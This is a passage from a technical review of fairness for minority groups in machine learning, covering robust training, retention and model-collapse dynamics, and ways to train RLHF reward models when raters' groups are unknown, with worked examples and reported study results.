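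For their autocomplete study, the same researchers trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, using another model to identify the dialect. They set the share of African-American English at five levels from 10% to 90% and trained one model with average loss and one with DRO at each level, which gave ten systems. They assigned 50 paid online workers to each combination of system and dialect, 1,000 in all. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the system's help and answered a survey.

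With DRO, median satisfaction among workers typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the proportion who said they would use the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly among workers typing Standard American English. If those retention rates held in every round, the minority group would level off at twice as many users with DRO, because the share leaving each round would be half as large.

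Nobody in the study used the system for more than one session, and the researchers never retrained a model on the people who stayed. Running the full loop with real users would have been too expensive, so they simulated the changes over time by feeding the survey answers into the retention model and interpolating between the five dialect mixtures.

The survey measured retention by asking workers whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. But the researchers had assigned the dialect, so a worker who retyped tweets in African-American English didn't necessarily write that way. Each combination also had only about 50 responses, so a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The study is reasonable evidence that DRO made the suggestions more useful for typing the minority dialect, but much weaker evidence that DRO would keep speakers of that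 dialect using a product.

### When deployment changes the data

The retention model is a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later has to predict. Researchers usually look for a stable point, where retraining the model on the data that results from its use returns the same model. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stable point can be very unfair. In one example, two groups start with 70% and 30% of users, and the share of the group with the higher loss shrinks each round. If the model is trained to minimize average loss, only users from the initial majority remain at the stable point.

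Repeated DRO does not always reach a stable point. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that it reaches one if the robust loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Jin and colleagues object that these conditions are strict and hard to check, and that Hashimoto and colleagues' work gives no general guarantee of convergence.

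Peet-Pare and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data in which people changed their features in response to the model. The groups' shares stayed at 80% and 20%, and no single linear boundary suited both. The table shows accuracy after 30 rounds, for the weakest response they tested:

| Training | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| DRO | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

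With DRO, the minority's accuracy rose 13 points and the majority's fell almost 21. If retention equaled accuracy and 200 of every 1,000 new users belonged to the minority, average-loss training would sustain about 435 minority users and 7,480 majority users, while DRO would sustain about 610 and 2,560. The minority's share would rise from 5.5% to 19%, but mostly because the majority would be about two-thirds smaller. A stable share therefore does not show that a system has kept its users.

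Jin and colleagues propose a different objective that needs no group labels. It adds a penalty for large individual losses:

average loss + ρ × average squared loss

In this formula, ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper proves that repeated training with the penalty converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For a version that uses group labels, it also proves that a larger ρ never widens the gap in loss between two groups at the stable point, provided the majority always has the lower loss. In tests with a small neural network, which does not meet the conditions for convergence, the penalties still narrowed the gap, though some runs were unstable.

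#### Evidence from a music service

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of a recommender that has to guess which of two kinds of music each arriving user prefers. A correct guess makes users of that kind more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. If the two kinds of user are hard enough to tell apart, then once one kind exceeds a certain share of users, the other starts to leave, and under further conditions it leaves completely.

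The tipping point can be surprisingly low, and it can change over time. In one simulation it was 35%, so one kind of user disappeared even though the two kinds were equally common. In another simulation with two equally common kinds, the tipping point started at 53%, and both kinds used the service more at first. The tipping point then fell to 49%, and one kind began to leave. Early growth in every group therefore doesn't prove that all of them will stay.

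The researchers also analyzed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted users as lost after 30 days of inactivity. Nearly half the users who mainly chose niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular music. Simulations fitted to the data also ended with the niche listeners leaving. These groups reflect taste, which the service can infer from its logs, and may not match any demographic group. The logs also can't show why people left. If the service lacked the music they wanted, better recommendations would not have kept them.

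### Retraining on a model's own output

A group's share of the training data can shrink even if none of its members leave. Language models increasingly learn from text written by earlier models, which tends to repeat common patterns and drop rare ones. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that it will hurt speakers of minority languages and dialects most, because their usage is already rare in the data.

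Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether such retraining widens gaps between groups. They trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies, then repeatedly retrained it on biographies that it had written itself. In one version, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. After each round, the model had to choose between a person's true profession and a similar one. The table shows the typical gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, in percentage points (the root mean square over 28 professions):

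| Text used for retraining | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Model continues real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Model writes new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

When the model continued real openings, its accuracy gap in favor of female nurses over male nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and its gap in favor of male attorneys over female attorneys grew from 21 points to 49. Retraining on human text left the gender gap about the same or slightly smaller, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increase.

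The last row of the table is less clear. The gap widened for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting level, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A model that has lost most of its ability may also lose some of its bias. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that unfairness appears before general decline, but the knowledge score also fell by several points in the run on human text, so a falling score is not specific to model-written data. They tested only one model, with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

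A developer watching the average loss would have noticed nothing wrong. In the run with real openings, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict text it generated itself.

Researchers dispute how quickly such a decline would happen in practice. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training only on model-written data leads to collapse, while a mixture with human data is safe if the model-written share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Position* (2025), a more skeptical paper than the one by Jarvis and colleagues with the same short title, argues that many studies assume conditions far from current practice. It calculates that, in one standard theoretical model, developers could train trillions of models in sequence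 before reaching total collapse.

A small group's rare usage can disappear almost immediately even if total collapse is trillions of rounds away. In this kind of model, each round draws a new data set of the same size according to the frequencies in the last one, so a dialect word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next data set. Without fresh human data, it can't come back.

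### What the retention model leaves out

#### Groups absent at launch

A group with no users at launch has a share of zero, so the guarantee does not cover it. Suppose a system has 8,500 users with a 10% error and gains 850 similar users each round. A new group then starts arriving at 150 users per round. With a 15% error, the group would need 18 rounds to reach the guarantee's floor of a 10% share. With a 30% error, its share would settle at 5.6% and never reach the floor. Newcomers with a poorly recognized accent may therefore have no guaranteed protection when they most need it.

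The retention model also treats arrivals as fixed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which recommendations affect who stays, and who stays affects who joins. If a shrinking group attracts fewer newcomers, its share of arrivals can fall below the floor too.

#### Groups whose language or needs change

In the retention model, a group can change in size, but its members' data always come from the same distribution. Real groups also adopt new words and use systems for new purposes. Jarvis and colleagues argue that language models favor frequent patterns from the past, which makes it hard for new terms to enter them. A group could therefore be served worse each year even if its share of users stayed the same. Retraining on recent data would help if the data included enough of the new usage.

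Departures can also change the makeup of a group. Suppose half of a group's members have a 10% error and half have a 50% error, for an average of 30%. If each person's chance of staying is one minus their error, 90% of the first half and 50% of the second half stay. The average error among those who remain falls to 24%, even though the model has not improved for anyone. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) comes closer to this situation by modeling individual users who quit after a wrong prediction, but it assigns every user to a known demographic group.

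#### Users who cannot leave

An employee may have to use the speech recognizer their employer bought, however badly it works for them. Their group's share of users then stays constant, as the premise of stability assumes, and their recordings stay in the training data. But a developer who relied on users leaving as a warning of poor service would miss the harm.

People may also stay despite worse treatment because their alternatives are no better. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on an online platform where minority drivers had faced a disparity. The odds that a minority driver had stopped receiving reviews were about 12% lower than for other drivers. The disparity did not come from a model's errors, so users of a speech recognizer may behave differently, but the result shows that a disadvantaged group is not always the first to leave.

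#### Users who adapt to the system

Speakers may learn to imitate an accent that the recognizer understands. The model's loss on their speech then falls and more of them keep using it, but they, rather than the developer, now do the work of adapting, and the model can no longer learn their usual accent from their recordings.

Some groups can adapt more easily than others. In another example from Jin and colleagues, people adjust their features to get a favorable decision, and the model raises its threshold in response. Accuracy ends up at 100% for the group with more resources to adjust but 88% for the group that can barely adjust, because the model now rejects some of that group's qualified members. The retention model would not show a problem, because the groups' shares never change.

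Users' preferences can also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that retrains on the outputs its users choose, while the users gradually come to prefer what it shows them. Suppose the system produces style A 60% of the time and style B 40%, and users' liking for each style matches those proportions, so they slightly prefer A. If they choose between two random outputs at a time, the next model produces A about 62% of the time. Users then come to like A a little more, and the cycle repeats. Wei and colleagues prove that with no outside data, a style with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only one produced.

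Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source leads to the same outcome regardless of the starting point. The proof requires more than five-sixths of the data to come from outside, even if users choose almost at random, because of its bound on how strongly one model affects the next. Less may be enough in practice. The analysis assumes that all users have the same preferences, so it doesn't cover what happens to a minority with different tastes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for differing preferences and also proves convergence results, but assumes that preferences stay fixed.

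#### Departures for reasons other than error

The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that performative prediction considers only changes that the model causes. People also leave because of price, a better competitor or a new phone. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that some may leave because the system treats members of their group unequally, depending on their outcome label. A group's average error doesn't capture any of these reasons.

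Even a few such departures can matter. In the earlier example, the group has 15% of arrivals and a 10% floor. If a competitor attracts an extra 5% of the group's members each round, a 15% error leaves retention at 80%, and the group settles at 750 users, or 8.1% of the total. To keep the group above the floor as the formula requires, the developer would have to cut the group's error to 10%, the same as everyone else's.

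## Language models trained on preferences from unidentified people

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They may have no record of which groups these raters or the chatbot's users belong to. In speech recognition, everyone can agree on which word the speaker said, but raters can disagree about which answer is better without any of them being wrong. A developer therefore can't treat the minority's choices simply as errors to reduce.

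### How a reward model averages over people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the scores:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

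Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

This procedure averages over people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that if group u supplies a share η_u of the comparisons and prefers y₁ with probability p_u, the best-fitting reward model predicts

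P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

If 90% of people always prefer answer A and 10% always prefer B, the reward model predicts a 90% chance that A is preferred and scores it about 2.2 points higher than B (the natural logarithm of 9). Unless the penalty is strong, the language model then gives almost everyone A. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the distance between the learned reward parameters and a group's own has a lower bound proportional to 1 − η_u, where η_u is the group's share of the population. With two groups, this bound is nine times as large for a 10% minority as for the 90% majority.

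They measured the effect by having GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
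| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would, but its weighted average accuracy was slightly higher than with equal groups.

There is less evidence on which real groups lose out. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of 60 US demographic groups. The study found significant mismatches and, in many cases, a considerable bias toward certain groups. It does not establish which users today's chatbots serve worst, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested, and a model can share someone's opinions and still give them poor answers.

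The raters may also differ from the users. If nobody from a group of users rates answers, reweighting the comparisons cannot represent that group's preferences.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues try to recover the hidden groups and then train one language model for all of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes all of that rater's choices, taken together, most likely.
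3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the language model to raise it.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a mixture of hidden groups. The method needs a rater ID on every comparison but no group labels. Suppose two groups have opposite preferences and each rater follows their group's preference 80% of the time. Even with perfect reward models, one comparison puts a rater in the wrong group 20% of the time. Five comparisons reduce this to about 6%, and eleven to about 1%.

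The developer also has to choose the number of groups. With three groups and only two reward models, at least two groups have to share a model, which averages their preferences again. Step 4 also ignores group size, so a cluster of a few careless or malicious raters would get the same priority as any other group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive movie reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are easy to reconcile because one review can satisfy both groups.

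The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and 60 simulated raters divided evenly between two groups. With the number of groups set correctly to two, EM had sorted every rater into the right group after four iterations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, judged by each group's preferences, for three pairs of groups:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, groups 1:1 | One reward model, groups 10:1 |
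|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 models by 8 to 12 points on the worse-served group. It beat the 1:1 models by 0.8 to 5.5 points, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers describe dividing MaxMin-RLHF's raters evenly. The test had only 50 prompts. If each counted once, a win rate would have a standard error of about seven points, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

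### When few raters belong to the minority

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the movie review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups about equally well only when the minority share was at least about 20%. The method trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons, so the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. A reward model for a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons therefore has about ten times the error of one trained on all of them.

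Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that people in different groups care about some of the same things. It learns a set of shared traits from everyone's comparisons, such as brevity or correctness, and gives each group its own weights on them:

θ_u = B w_u

Here θ_u contains group u's reward parameters, B describes the traits, and w_u contains the group's weights. Only the weights have to be learned from the group's own comparisons.

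The researchers tested it on movie reviews and school math problems. For the math problems, the majority preferred short solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones, though both groups also valued correct answers. The table shows the average score of the language model's answers by the minority's standards. Training with the groups' true preferences gave 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the math problems.

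| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Math: MaxMin-RLHF | Math: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better with small minorities on both tasks, but worse on the math problems once the minority reached 15%. In each task, the researchers had given the groups a shared preference, which the method exploits.

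SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the developer knows each rater's group. If the groups are unknown, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest clustering the raters first, as MaxMin-RLHF does. But the clustering would have to find the small minority, and a panel of 60 raters would probably include no one from a 1% group.

### Clustering raters by the answers they choose

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) presents preference-aware RLHF, which also infers the groups. The method describes each rater by the average content and length of the answers they preferred, clusters the raters, and trains a separate reward model on each cluster. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it needs several comparisons from each rater.

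The researchers simulated 60 raters in three groups, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Each rater compared answers to between 15 and 18 prompts. The true groups served only to score the results:

| Group | One reward model | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

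Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 40.3% to 63.5%, although the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). The group that the single model had served best became the worst served, even though its accuracy also rose.

Gopinadh and colleagues call mode 1 the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so its initial advantage can't have come from its size. They trained reward models but no language model. To train a language model with these reward models, a developer would have to assign each user to a cluster or combine the reward models into one objective, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

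### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

If a developer has only one comparison from each anonymous rater, even unlimited data may not show whether there are groups at all. Suppose 90% of raters choose answer A over answer B. At least three different populations could produce this result:

- **Two groups:** 90% of people always prefer A and 10% always prefer B.
- **Inconsistent raters:** everyone has the same mild preference and chooses A nine times in ten.
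- **Indifferent raters:** 80% always prefer A, and the other 20% have no preference but have to choose, so they pick at random.

In the first population, if the chatbot gives answer A with probability p, the majority gets its preferred answer with probability p and the minority with probability 1 − p. The max-min policy therefore gives each answer half the time. In the other two populations, it always gives A, because nobody has a lasting preference for B. If the chatbot always gave A in the first population, the minority would never get its preferred answer. If it gave each answer half the time in the second, people would get a worse answer half the time for no benefit.

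Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove exactly how much such data leave open. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1 and define three quantities for each question:

- μ is the average choice over everyone, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- τ is the variance between people's own average choices, and measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if people could say so. (It is unrelated to the minimum group share.)

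Anonymous two-way choices reveal μ and nothing else. Every combination that satisfies the following limits fits the data equally well:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When μ = 0.8, lasting disagreement can range from 0, as with the inconsistent raters, to 0.36, as with the two groups.

Asking the same person the same question twice reveals τ, because

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person changes their answer) = τ/2

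A "no preference" option reveals α. Together, these two additions distinguish all three populations:

| | Two groups | Inconsistent raters | Indifferent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Two people disagree | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| One person changes their answer | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Choose "no preference" if offered | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Max-min policy | A half the time | Always A | Always A |

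The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would seem to have a firmer preference than they do.

The number of answers needed is also a problem, because the analysis treats each question separately. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues with 512 anonymous answers per question, at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option were enough to tell the cases apart reliably. Their formal guarantee requires far more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 anonymous answers, to classify one question correctly with 95% probability when τ and α are each 0.1 away from the developer's cutoffs.

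### Three answers or several comparisons

Asking several people the same question can show that they disagree about it, but not whether the same people disagree with the majority on other questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies how to recover the whole distribution of preferences. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length, and that the weights β vary between people.

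Two-way choices can fail to reveal opposing groups even in a very simple case. If half of people have weights β and the other half have −β, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared which answer they got.

Choices among three answers can distinguish people with opposing preferences from people who are indifferent. Suppose half of people prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, with weights of 2 and −2 on a length score of −1, 0 or 1. When offered all three lengths, 44% choose the long answer, 44% the short one and 12% the medium one. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

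Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that, with infinitely many people, one choice among three answers from each person is enough to identify the distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in every feature, that the questions people get do not depend on their preferences, and that extreme weights are rare enough. It identifies how common each kind of preference is, but not which people have it.

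The alternative is to collect many varied two-way comparisons from each person. The number required grows with the number of features, so a realistic reward model with thousands of features would need thousands of comparisons per person.

#### Tests of the three-way choice

Their training method, EM-DPO, is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains one language model for each hidden type and gives each rater a probability of belonging to each type. The researchers tested it on three simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each simulated person made a single choice. The table shows accuracy for each personality, using whichever of the trained models suited that personality best:

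| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two answers | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three answers | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering a third answer raised the lowest accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4%, still far below the 71.0% achieved with true labels. Although the groups could be identified in principle, the method did not find them accurately.

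EM-DPO did better on survey opinions from four countries, where each simulated person answered 32 questions. Accuracy for Britain, the smallest and worst-served group, rose from 68.1% with ordinary DPO to 71.0%, close to the 70.3% achieved with true labels. Accuracy for Indonesia fell from 73.2% to 71.5%.

### Why comparisons don't show who is worst off

Even if the developer has identified the groups perfectly, max-min training still requires knowing which group is worst off. Comparisons only provide information about the difference in reward between answers. Someone who finds both answers excellent and someone who finds both useless can make the same choice. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but can change which group has the lowest reward.

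Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of people. The last column adds 4 to the rewards of the third type:

| Summary | Prefers long | Prefers short | Slightly prefers medium | Slightly prefers medium, plus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
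| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the original rewards, and ignoring the penalty for changing the language model, the max-min policy always gives a medium summary, and everyone gets a reward of 1. After adding 4, the max-min policy gives short and long summaries half the time each, so the first two types get a reward of 2 and the third gets 4. Nobody's choices have changed, so the developer couldn't determine from any comparison data which policy is right.

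Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards rank answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. This rules out max-min. They recommend the plain average, but prove that even this can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. In the example, short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but ordinary DPO favors the medium one because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem that pooling people's choices can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

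One solution is to put the rewards on a common scale. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from each group's reward a constant based on how the original language model would score. It then combines existing language models, one for each known preference, which takes much less computation than the repeated training that MaxMin-RLHF requires. But the common scale is still a convention and doesn't measure how satisfied each group is.

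Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the highest regret, which is the difference between the reward a group gets and what it would get from a language model trained for it alone. Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels out. In the summary example, this rule always chooses an even split between short and long summaries. On the survey data, their combined model had a maximum regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. The personality results list four groups for only three personalities, so the regret there seems to be for the groups the method inferred.

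Regret can also mislead, because a group's regret is zero when no available answer is any good for that group, however badly the chatbot serves it. The size of a reward difference depends partly on how consistently people choose, so a group of careless raters will seem to care less about the outcome. To find out how well off people are, the developer needs something besides comparisons, such as ratings of individual answers.

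### Groupwise learning when membership is known

A developer who knows users' groups can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do this with a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). It needs only one comparison per person, but it requires each person's group memberships both in training and in use. The methods differ in what they need to know:

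| Method | Group labels in training | Several comparisons per rater | User's group when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | No | Yes | No |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Yes | No | No |
| Preference-aware RLHF | No | Yes | Yes, as an inferred cluster |
| EM-DPO with minimum regret | No | Yes, or three-way choices | No |
| GLHF | Yes | No | Yes |

GLHF keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture, and that user's comparison updates all of them. Brodkey and colleagues measure the result by distortion:

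distortion for group k = (group's welfare under its best fixed policy) / (group's welfare under the trained policy)

A fixed policy gives everyone the same answer probabilities. A distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would under the fixed policy that is best for it, and higher values mean it does worse.

They tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure welfare. The six overlapping groups included everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise and gender. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group in this test and in a second one, where a language model rated six answers to a question while playing different personas:

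| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Standard group-blind method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, both group-blind methods served the worst-off group less well than choosing a coffee at random. They raised overall welfare while leaving several groups worse off. Random choice did much worse in the second test, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

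GLHF's guarantee weakens for small groups. The main term in its error bound is proportional to

1/√(T p_k)

where T is the number of people sampled and p_k is group k's share of the population. The bound for a 1% group is therefore about five times that for a 25% group. With four possible answers, six groups and the settings of the coffee study, guaranteeing with 95% probability that no fixed policy beats GLHF by more than 10 percentage points in a group takes about 200,000 people from that group. If the group makes up 5% of users, the developer would have to sample about four million people. The coffee results suggest that GLHF can work well with far fewer.

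Brodkey and colleagues note that chatbots with user accounts already have information such as custom instructions, settings and saved memories. This information helps an unrecorded group only if the developer has used it to define a matching group. If the information is unrelated to people's preferences, no method can guarantee better worst-case welfare than the best group-blind method.

### Robust training without any groups

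A developer could give more weight to comparisons with high loss instead of searching for groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does this for DPO. Within each batch, its method shifts at most a share ρ of the total weight between comparisons to make the weighted loss as high as possible, then updates the language model to reduce that loss. The paper proves that using batches of n comparisons instead of the whole data set adds an error that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n).

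In the example where 90% of raters choose A, the reweighting moves weight to the people who chose B. With ρ = 0.2, their share rises from 10% to 30%, so a flexible model would learn a 70% preference for A instead of 90%. With ρ = 0.4 or more, it would learn no preference. It would also learn no preference under CVaR if the minimum share is at or below 20%, the critical share for this example.

The method weakens the preference for A whether the people who chose B are a minority who consistently prefer it, choose inconsistently, or have no preference, because the data are the same in all three cases. If they are such a minority, the weaker preference for A is a reasonable compromise. Otherwise, the training has only weakened a preference that everyone shares or that nobody opposes.

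In the earlier tests of robust training on text, such as the autocomplete study and the classifiers for hateful tweets, the training data gave the next word or the label, so the method did not have to settle disagreements over what the output should be.

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) also trains a model without group labels. It trains the model to do well on every distribution of preferences within a set distance of the data, which suits modest shifts in what people want. A small minority with opposite preferences may be much farther from the average, and a distance large enough to include it would also include many populations that don't exist.

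*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that with anonymous data, training can recover at most one set of identifiable reward parameters, however the developer chooses the questions. But if the developer can weight each person's answers separately for each question, training can recover any weighted average of people's preferences. Rater IDs would therefore be useful even without demographic information, though the developer would still have to decide whose answers should get more weight.

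Even with recorded groups, robust preference training has had mixed results. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested DPO on HelpSteer3, a set of preference comparisons from several known sources, and measured accuracy on the source each model predicted worst. These sources are not groups of users, but the training problem is similar:

| Way of sampling the sources | Qwen2.5-3B, worst source | Llama3.2-3B, worst source |
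|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Equal weights | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| The paper's adaptive method | 79.3% | 77.4% |

The adaptive method gives more weight to sources with high loss. It beat equal weights on both models, but on Llama it did almost three points worse than fixed weights. Average accuracy on Llama does not show this gap, because it was slightly higher with the adaptive method (81.9% against 81.8%).

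## Measuring group harm after deployment without group records

Suppose a company replaces its speech recognizer with one trained for the worst-served group and wants to know whether speakers with a minority accent are better off. Its logs contain recordings and the recognizer's transcripts, but usually not what people said, so someone has to transcribe a sample by hand before the company can count errors. The company then knows each sampled user's error rate but still doesn't know their accent.

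In an illustrative sample of 100 users, the old model had an error rate of 40% for 20 users and 10% for the other 80. The new model has an error rate of 25% for 20 users and 15% for the other 80. CVaR at 20% has therefore fallen from 40% to 25%, as intended. If the minority are the 20 worst-served users under both models, their error rate has fallen by 15 percentage points. But if they were among the 80 better-served users under the old model and are the 20 worst-served under the new one, their error rate has risen from 10% to 25%.

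The company can learn more by running both models on the same recordings and measuring the change in each user's error. CVaR limits these changes just as it limits losses, so no group with at least 20% of users can have become worse off, on average, by more than the average of the worst 20% of changes. That average is 5 points if the same people are worst served by both models, and 15 points if 20 previously well-served people have taken their place. The company can be sure that every group of that size gained only if this average is a fall in error. Few companies will see that result, because worst-group training usually raises some users' error.

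Comparing this year's logs with last year's is less informative, because the average error also falls when the worst-served speakers leave.

### Worst-case performance over all large subpopulations

A company can monitor CVaR after release by grading new recordings. CVaR puts an upper bound on the error of every group above a chosen size, including groups that nobody has named. The company can also report the smallest group size at which that bound stays acceptable, as described earlier for the estimate α\*. Neither figure gives the actual error of any particular group.

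The ceiling is often too high, partly because of chance. Suppose every user has a true error rate of 10% and the company grades ten recordings from each as right or wrong. The fifth of users with the most errors will have an average measured error rate of about 24% by chance alone. With 100 recordings each, the figure is about 14%.

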